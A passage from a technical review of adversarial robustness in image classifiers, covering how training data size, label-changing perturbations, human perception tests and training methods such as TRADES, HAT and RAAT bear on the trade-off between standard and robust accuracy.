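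At a budget of 2/255, a smaller network scored 94.63% after ordinary training, 92.69% after adversarial training and 95.15% after robust self-training. Robust self-training scored highest, but it was the only one of the three to use the unlabelled images. Ordinary self-training gained 1.2 points from those images in the table above, and a similar gain here would put the ordinary network slightly ahead.

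The labels from the ordinary network matter too. Another method assigned no labels to the same images and used them only to make the network's output consistent under attack. Its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of plain adversarial training.

### A task that needs exponentially many examples

In the task from Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of features, which is only about 55 for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task where it grows exponentially. They proved that for any training set size n, there is a family of two-class tasks with these properties:

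- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning algorithm finds a classifier with 100% standard accuracy for every task.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

Each example in this task has d features. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a randomly chosen rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last feature equals the label times a tiny number δ.

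The sign of the tiny feature always gives the right label, so a classifier that uses only this feature has perfect standard accuracy. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the feature to zero. Someone who knows the rule can get perfect robust accuracy for any budget below 1 by ignoring the tiny feature, rounding the others to +1 or −1 and applying the rule.

A learner has to work out the rule from examples, and a random rule has no pattern. For n = 50,000, the proof uses d = 23, which gives 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker has removed the tiny feature, the learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

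With too little data, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is severe. A learner that relies on the tiny feature has perfect standard accuracy but no robustness, while one that ignores it has about 50.6% standard and robust accuracy. The trade-off disappears with enough data to cover every combination.

The result describes a worst case, because the random rule's answer for one combination gives no information about its answer for another. Photographs of dogs, by contrast, resemble each other in ways that a learner can use. Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough if inputs are bounded and a classifier exists that is robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Their proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which becomes robust once almost every new input has a training example nearby.

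Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. They estimated that the images vary in about 28 independent ways, and that bringing the nearest training image to an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, more than anyone could collect. Neural networks can generalise from fewer images than this, so their data requirements have to be measured separately.

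### Data size and low-variance directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does. If the score of the correct class leads by a large enough margin, no attack within the ℓ2 budget, here 36/255 (about 0.14), can change the prediction. The share of such images is the certified robust accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy.

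When models were trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes with the same total computation, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Using more computation on the same images helped much less. The curves for MNIST and CIFAR-100 were similar, and they flatten near chance level and near 100%.

With suitable settings, the networks were large enough to fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but they did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert also built a single architecture that reached 93.2% standard accuracy with one setting of the loss function, and 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. It could learn either task well, but no setting produced both results at once.

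Prach and Lampert then looked for features in CIFAR-10 that correspond to the tiny feature in their theorem. They used principal component analysis, which sorts the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 directions and trained both an ordinary and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
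|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Directions 513 to 3,072 contain 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them. A robust network does no better than guessing, because the attacker can obscure such small differences. The final 1,024 directions contain 0.02% of the variance and still allow 39% accuracy. These results support the claim of Tsipras and colleagues that an attacker can reverse some of the predictive information in photographs. The measurements rely on a much stricter definition of a feature than the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

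But most of this information is redundant. With only the first 512 directions, the ordinary network reaches 91% accuracy, 3 points less than with all of them. Losing the other directions therefore can't explain most of the 16-point difference in standard accuracy between the two settings of the loss function. Some of the first 512 directions also have little variance, so the ordinary network may be using fragile information there too. But the table is at least compatible with a shortage of data, meaning that robust networks could in principle learn more from the high-variance directions if they had more than 50,000 images.

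### Does the accuracy loss grow or shrink with more data?

Two groups tested whether the loss of standard accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, and they reported opposite trends.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, mainly on MNIST. As they added images, this benefit shrank, and eventually the networks trained without it were more accurate.

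Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. On MNIST, they found that adversarial training gave a more accurate network than standard training, but the difference faded with more images. They attribute the disagreement about MNIST to different starting weights, which made their training work better.

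On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the two groups found similar losses of standard accuracy. Both trained networks on an equal mix of unmodified images and images attacked with a budget of 2/255. Standard accuracy fell by 2.1 points for Tsipras and colleagues (from 92.20% to 90.13%) and by 1.9 points for Raghunathan and colleagues (from 94.63% to 92.69%). The groups disagree about what happens with fewer images, where training details such as the starting weights probably matter more.

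The size of the attack may also matter. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of up to 8/255, whereas the small network in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment could not fit images attacked beyond 2/255. On the full MNIST training set, Tsipras and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at an ℓ∞ attack size of 0.1 (99.36%, compared with 99.31% after ordinary training), but a loss of about 2 points at 0.3.

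*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) showed how ε can determine the trend. The paper studied linear classifiers for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, limited the size of each weight, and measured loss instead of accuracy. A case with one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose the feature times the label has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and its weight may range from −1 to 1.

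The ordinary learner averages this product over the training examples and uses a weight of +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the average. The robust learner does the same if the average is more than ε from zero. Otherwise it uses a weight of 0, because an attacker could reverse the feature. The table, worked out by hand, gives the robust learner's expected extra loss on unmodified inputs.

| Training examples | Extra loss, ε = 0.5 | Extra loss, ε = 1.5 |
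|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At ε = 0.5, the extra loss grows at first because the ordinary learner learns to use the feature from fewer examples. The extra loss then shrinks as the robust learner learns to use it too. At ε = 1.5, the attacker can always reverse the feature. More data only make the robust learner ignore the feature more consistently, so the extra loss keeps growing.

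Chen and colleagues proved that the same happens with many features. If ε is smaller than the mean of every useful feature, the extra loss grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. The closer ε is to the means, the longer the growth lasts. If ε is larger than all the means, the extra loss grows with every added example and approaches a fixed limit.

Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi found in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can even make the robust model itself worse on unmodified inputs. In the example with ε = 1.5, the robust learner uses the feature about 31% of the time after 4 training examples, but only about 2% after 64.

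Photographs probably contain some features that an attacker can reverse and others that only take more data to learn robustly. If so, the loss could grow or shrink over the same range of training set sizes, depending on ε. This might explain why the two CIFAR-10 experiments differ, though the theorem covers only linear classifiers. The theorem also can't explain why adversarial training helps on small MNIST subsets, because the extra loss in this model is never negative. Adversarial training does help in the staircase without steps.

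Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated their curve and concluded that enough data should eliminate the trade-off on CIFAR-10. But with their largest training set, the loss was still about 2 points at a small budget, and a curve that falls towards zero looks much like one that levels off at half a point. Larger training sets are needed to tell the two apart.

### Synthetic images

The most common way to get more CIFAR-10 images is now to generate them with a diffusion model. Prach and Lampert took 1 million such images from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) and trained on subsets of different sizes. Certified robust accuracy kept rising past 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. For 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size, the gains eventually shrank, possibly because of the networks' size or the images' quality.

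The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite was also trained on 1 million generated images, with a more carefully designed training method. It reached 78.1% certified robust accuracy, compared with about 62% for their own networks without additional images. Its makers used a model trained on 940 million other images to help select the generated ones, so some of the improvement may come from those 940 million images.

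The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues was trained with 300 million synthetic images, but it is also much larger than early robust networks, so we can't attribute its higher accuracy to the images alone.

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 uses no photographs beyond the original 50,000. If training on its images makes a classifier more robust, the original photographs already contained information that adversarial training had failed to extract. In that case, the shortage of data is partly a weakness of the training method, and a better method might need fewer images.

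Synthetic images can also improve ordinary networks, as unlabelled images did in work by Raghunathan and colleagues. To measure how much robustness still lowers accuracy with 300 million images, one would have to train an ordinary network of the same size on the same images.

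## Perturbations that change the correct answer

If an allowed perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, the label is still "3", so the test counts the correct answer, "5", as wrong. More training data can't fix this error in the test.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example from MNIST in which changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel usually changes more pixels than that but leaves it a 3. If the attacker may change 20 pixels, a network that withstands every allowed attack must classify the 5 as a 3. A lower limit excludes the 5, but it also excludes many harmless changes, and the network may still fail on those.

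The same problem arises with any distance measure that puts an image closer to some image of another class than to some image of its own class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure without this flaw is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled image.

### Digits that people relabelled

To find such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for digits of other classes. They rotated and shifted these slightly, picked the closest match, and changed the test digit to look more like it, within the budget. They made 100 images for each budget and mixed them with unmodified digits. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

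The table also gives the share of relabelled digits on which each of two networks agreed with people. One network had ordinary training, and the other had PGD training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Digits relabelled by people | Ordinary network agrees | PGD-trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

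Only the middle row lies within the PGD-trained network's budget, and it involves few images. But the pattern also held across a series of networks, which agreed with people less often as the ℓ∞ budget in training increased. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and people gave 88% of them a different label when changes of up to 0.4 were allowed. Tramèr and colleagues then tested these digits on a network that is proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade digits. The proof is valid, but for some changes it guarantees that the network will keep its original answer even though the correct answer is now different.

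MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.3, yet people gave a different label to 21 of 100 digits changed within that budget. Separation between the images in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that every image close to one of them has the same correct label.

Two kinds of robustness conflict here: ignoring changes that don't affect the correct answer and responding to changes that do. Standard accuracy doesn't reveal this conflict, since every network in the comparison agreed with people on 99% of unmodified digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so digits like the altered ones hardly ever occur in the test set. A network can also rely on features that are robust but have little to do with the digit's identity. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 in MNIST,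 even under an attack of size 0.4. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits made robust networks agree with people more often on the altered digits, but still less often than the ordinary network.

### A predicted limit for CIFAR-10

These MNIST budgets are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger networks and datasets could raise robust accuracy, which led them to ask whether perturbations of 8/255 can change the correct label.

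They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, ranging from poor to very good. They measured image quality by FID, a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where 0 means no difference. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For N weights and D training images with an FID of 0, it is

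loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 stays constant. For worse images, this lower limit on the loss is higher, at 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16. Robust accuracy in their experiments was close to 1.26 − 0.75 · loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Within their range, the fits predicted the loss for two generator settings left out of the fitting and indicated that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The largest network, with 366 million weights, reached 73.71%.

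Progress beyond that would be slow, because the formula predicts that halving the remaining distance to the floor takes about 370 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the computation behind their best network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their network's continued lead on RobustBench is consistent with slow progress but doesn't test the limit.

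The limit is much less certain. The 90% figure is for perfect synthetic images. For the best generator, which had an FID of 1.65, the same formula gives a limit of about 84%. A second formula, which allows for overfitting to poor images, has a floor of 0.52 even with perfect images, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy.

The existence of a floor is also partly an assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler curve without one, which predicts a loss of 0.50 for one generator at 10^25 operations. In the formula with a floor, the loss for the same generator can never fall below 0.56. Both predictions are extrapolated from training runs thousands of times smaller. Those runs all used one dataset, one family of networks and one training method, so a different method could have a different limit.

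### People's answers on the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether the remaining errors were due to the networks. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed them to three members of the research group and to GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. The three people chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unmodified versions.

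On average, the participants chose the original label for about 64% of the attacked images. If they labeled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit of 90%.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters never saw the 7,371 images, and they made mistakes even on the unmodified versions of the images they did see. The attack lowered their accuracy by 25%, so they would have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 images without it, which accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points missing from their score. The limit from the formula also changes by several points depending on the choice of formula and image quality, so its agreement with the human score could be a coincidence.

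The individual images give a more direct estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. They call the other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently changed the image to show a different animal or vehicle. In the rest, the object had mostly become unrecognisable.

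Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Images whose correct label changed or that became unrecognizable therefore account for about 7 points of its 26-point robust error. The other 19 points come from images that people could still identify, so a better classifier could in principle get them right. Four raters are too few for precise numbers, but the estimate would have to be far off for invalid images to account for most of the error.

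Invalid images in adversarial training might also reduce standard accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the training attack changed into something between a horse and a dog. The image is still labeled a horse, and training on such examples could make the network worse at distinguishing the two classes. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing these images from training, but they don't measure the effect on accuracy, so its size is unclear.

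### Whether small changes fool people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested people's responses to adversarial images more carefully. It attacked ten ImageNet networks at once with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns to stop them from processing it further. They then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

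People who saw adversarial images only briefly made more mistakes on them than on images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so the loss of image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. When neither of the two classes offered was correct, they also favoured the one that the attack was aimed at. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object, and Elsayed and colleagues took this as evidence that the correct label had not changed.

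In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, the answers leaned towards the networks' answer by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The influence was reliable but small. People had to choose between nearly identical pictures, and they would not have mistaken the object for a cat.

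*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a reason for caution about such forced choices. It found that people agreed only weakly with networks on other kinds of adversarial images, and that this agreement came partly from educated guesses based on colour and the available answers. With these factors controlled, agreement fell to near chance.

The effect is far stronger when the attacked network is robust. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered ImageNet photographs to people for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine kinds of animal. With perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations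 of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing probably doesn't explain the changed answers.

A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two photographs, but Gaziv and colleagues note that most attack studies use 3 or less. It is also about five times as long as the largest perturbation allowed in the ImageNet ranking, where each of the 150,528 values may change by up to 4/255. The experiment shows that fairly small perturbations can change what people see, but it doesn't show that perturbations within the usual ImageNet budget can.

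### Human vision as a proof that both are possible

Elsayed and colleagues, like Bubeck and colleagues, suggest that the brain might be an "existence proof" that robust recognition is possible. But nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so researchers have to attack networks and show people the resulting images. Like a weak attack on a network, this method can only overestimate human robustness.

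Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison between people and networks fairer by also testing networks on perturbations designed for a separately trained copy. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to cause the same error rate in people as in the robust network. People are therefore more robust than this network, at least against this type of attack, but far from immune.

Whether people are robust also depends on how the correct label is defined. If everyone sees a dog in an altered picture of a horse, one could say that the attack fooled them or that the correct label is now "dog". Under the second interpretation, people with enough time to look are robust by definition, so their robustness is not an empirical finding.

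Human vision shows that a system can recognise everyday objects well while ignoring most perturbations that defeat ordinary networks. This is good evidence that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict for broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The evidence is weaker for the full ImageNet task, which includes many dog breeds, because both Elsayed and Gaziv used broader classes, since most people don't know the fine ones.

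### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose to change what robust training aims for. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for an image x, and q(y|x) the network's estimate. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are equal. The usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), are

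usual robust error = E[ max over allowed x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE = E[ max over allowed x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

Suppose the true probability that a photograph shows a dog is 95%, and a perturbation lowers it to 70% by making the image more ambiguous. The network should still output 95% under the usual definition of robustness, but 70% under SCORE. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero and the lowest possible standard error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

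Nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed photograph, so SCORE can't be computed directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let C be the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Then

|usual robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C

C doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the usual error lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But once the usual error is below C, reducing the error further raises the lower limit. At that point, the network's answers vary less than the true probabilities.

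Pang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with squared error in existing training methods. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this raised standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.14% to 49.44%. With a larger network and a million generated images, they also halved the weight of the robustness penalty, and standard accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60% while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%.

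These gains don't solve the problem of invalid images. In testing, Pang and colleagues assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the most probable label, so their test is identical to the usual one. It still counts an error when a perturbation turns a horse into a dog and the network correctly answers "dog". Dropping the assumption would require the correct label of every perturbed image, and a program that could supply those labels would already solve the classification task.

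The new definition can also miss a real weakness. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that gives the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero even though an attacker who shifts only the weak features can reverse nearly all its answers. The usual definition counts these reversals as errors because it keeps each example's original class as the correct answer. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off can remain with limited training data, since the network still has to learn the true probabilities from examples.

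## Training methods that reduce the accuracy cost

Most researchers keep the usual definition of robust error and look for training methods that lose less standard accuracy. Many of these methods build on TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Raghunathan and colleagues combined with unlabelled images.

### Two kinds of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based TRADES on a simple identity. A classifier fails the robustness test on an image for one of two reasons:

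- It mislabels the unmodified image. The share of such images is the standard error.
- It labels the unmodified image correctly, but some allowed perturbation takes the image across the decision boundary. The share of such images is the boundary error.

No image belongs to both groups, so

robust error = standard error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error for every classifier, whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict. If the classes are r-separated and ε is smaller than r, some classifier makes both terms zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example where accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. The Bayes classifier has no standard error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the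 same answer has 50% standard error and no boundary error, so it is more robust than the Bayes classifier.

Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. TRADES minimises a smooth substitute:

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on unmodified images. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. This second term doesn't use the correct label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. Plain adversarial training uses a single term, L(f(x′), y), to train for both the correct label and stability under attack.

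Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form bounds how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible standard error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. When it is near zero, TRADES is almost ordinary training. When it is very large, the network can lower its loss most by giving every image the same output. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The boundary error in the table is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack.

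| 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers standard accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by only 0.25 points.

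### Why a tunable curve doesn't prove a limit

A curve like this can look like direct evidence of a necessary trade-off, but its slope comes largely from the method. Call the ordinary loss S and the robustness penalty B. Suppose network A has the lowest possible S + βB, and network A′ has the lowest possible S + β′B for a larger weight β′. Then

S(A) + βB(A) ≤ S(A′) + βB(A′)

S(A′) + β′B(A′) ≤ S(A) + β′B(A)

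Adding these gives B(A′) ≤ B(A), and the first line then gives S(A′) ≥ S(A). So with perfect training, a larger weight can never reduce the ordinary loss, whatever the images are. The curve would be flat if one network minimised both terms, so a sloping curve shows that training didn't find one. The cause could be the architecture, the amount of data or the loss function.

Later results also lie well beyond this curve. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues is both more accurate and more robust than every point on it. That network is far larger and was trained on far more images, so the comparison is weak evidence about TRADES itself, but it shows that the curve is not a limit for CIFAR-10.

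Ideally, researchers would show that a new method reduces the loss of standard accuracy by comparing it with a baseline on the same network and data, over a range of weights on robustness. Otherwise, a method that improves standard accuracy but reduces robustness may only have moved to another point on the baseline's trade-off curve. The right attack for the comparison depends on the method. AutoAttack is a reasonable test when a method changes only the training, because the finished network has the usual structure. A method that changes how the network computes its answer needs an attack designed for that change.

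### Smaller margins, dropout and boundary images

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further than necessary in some directions. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training images with twice the usual adversarial perturbation. It labels each one with the class that a network trained without adversarial examples predicts for the same image under the usual perturbation. This label is often wrong for the original image. The network thus learns to keep its prediction for perturbations up to size ε and to allow a different one for larger perturbations.

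*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists HAT at 84.90% standard accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper's own network with plain PGD training reached 82.92% and 46.74%, about 2 points lower on both measures.

HAT probably also beats the TRADES curve. TRADES networks with about 85% standard accuracy had about 48% robust accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack would give a lower figure, since its result was 4 points below that of 100-step PGD on a TRADES network that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained. HAT's advantage would then be roughly 5 points, although differences in training recipe could explain part of it.

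The evidence is less clear on CIFAR-100. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists HAT at 59.19% standard and 23.75% robust accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for plain PGD training. HAT's standard accuracy is 2.63 points higher but its robust accuracy is 1.27 points lower, which could be a move along the same trade-off curve.

Reducing the size of the perturbations is not enough by itself to keep robust accuracy high. MMA, a 2020 method that chooses a separate perturbation size for each training image, has 85.50% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than HAT, but only 37.20% robust accuracy.

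In their study of r-separation, Yang and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of adding dropout to robust training methods. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step to discourage memorisation. It is inactive at test time, so it does not hinder an attacker. The networks trained with dropout generalised better to new images, which fits the researchers' view that robust networks lose accuracy because they generalise poorly. This result is hard to explain if the images alone determine how much accuracy is lost.

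Wang, Ye and colleagues defined a boundary image as one that the network labels correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual strength, can make it mislabel. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness, but reducing the strength by a suitable amount improved its standard accuracy, so at least some of the accuracy loss is unnecessary for robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

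Their method, RAAT, uses a weak attack on boundary images and adds a penalty that aligns changes inside the network with changes in the image. Ideally, if an attack changes an image by Δ, then applying a fraction μ of Δ should produce the same fraction μ of the change in each layer:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) )

Here h is the output of a layer. A perturbation may change h as long as the network's final label stays the same. In practice, RAAT makes two randomly altered copies of each training image, for example by cropping, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked copies and trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies.

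On CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's standard accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, from 46.74% to 47.94%. On a WideResNet-28-10, standard accuracy barely changed (87.49% to 87.54%), while robust accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. These figures are averages of three runs, which typically vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the gains in robust accuracy are probably real. However, most of the gap in standard accuracy remains, since an ordinary network reaches roughly 95%.

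Wang and Liu (2025) proposed a related method, RPAT, in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They found that a robust network's internal response changes less on attacked images it misclassifies than on those it classifies correctly. They concluded that training makes the network too insensitive to these perturbations, and that its response should change smoothly as an image approaches the decision boundary. In the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, RPAT has 82.27% standard and 50.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, negligibly higher than the 82.09% and 50.72% of an earlier method, ReBAT. Adding RAAT to ReBAT gave 82.76% and 51.65%.

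All these comparisons use one setting per method, and the setting can affect the results more than the choice of method. Wang, Liu and colleagues list ReBAT at 78.71% standard and 51.49% robust accuracy for the same architecture. The two versions of ReBAT differ by more than 3 points in standard accuracy, which is several times RAAT's gain.

Both groups also rank methods by the average of standard and robust accuracy, which can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 80.75% standard accuracy and no robustness would score 40.4, higher than four of the nine earlier methods in the comparison with RAAT, though those methods use a smaller network.

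### Comparing whole curves

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared whole curves of accuracy against robustness in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*. They argue that a fixed weighted sum of the standard and adversarial losses can't reach the best combinations of the two, because the gradients of the losses often point in different directions. In the extreme case, if the gradients are exactly opposite and equally large, an equal mix of them is zero and training stops.

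CA-AT measures the angle between the standard and adversarial gradients at each step. If the angle exceeds a chosen limit, CA-AT adds enough of the standard gradient to the adversarial one to bring the update within that limit. Otherwise, it uses the standard gradient alone. The curve produced by varying the limit was mostly better on both accuracy and robustness than the curve produced by varying the loss weight in ordinary mixed training.

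However, the robust accuracies are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CA-AT had 86.59% standard accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for the baseline. If the 74.42% were right, a small network trained on 50,000 images would be about as robust as the much larger network from Bartoldson and colleagues. When Xue and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.33%. A targeted version of the FAB attack reduced accuracy to 40.44% at the same budget, so PGD was clearly missing many harmful perturbations.

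Even at 8/255, CA-AT had a robust accuracy of 63.01% under AutoPGD, which is part of AutoAttack, compared with 39.96% for the baseline. CA-AT also beat the baseline under nearly all the other attacks. But if CA-AT makes gradients less useful to an attacker, it could score higher without making the network more robust. An attack that doesn't depend on the network's gradients would better test whether the trade-off curve really moved.

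### Combining an accurate and a robust network

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, mix the class probabilities of an ordinary network, g, with those of a robust network, h:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

The weight α is at least one half. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, even when the right answers are for attacked images and the wrong ones are for unmodified images. Ordinary networks under attack are often extremely confident in wrong answers.

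To limit the damage from this overconfidence, Bai and colleagues give the ordinary network's preferred class a probability of 1 and all others 0. The combination then follows the robust network only if

h(robust network's class) − h(ordinary network's class) > (1 − α)/α

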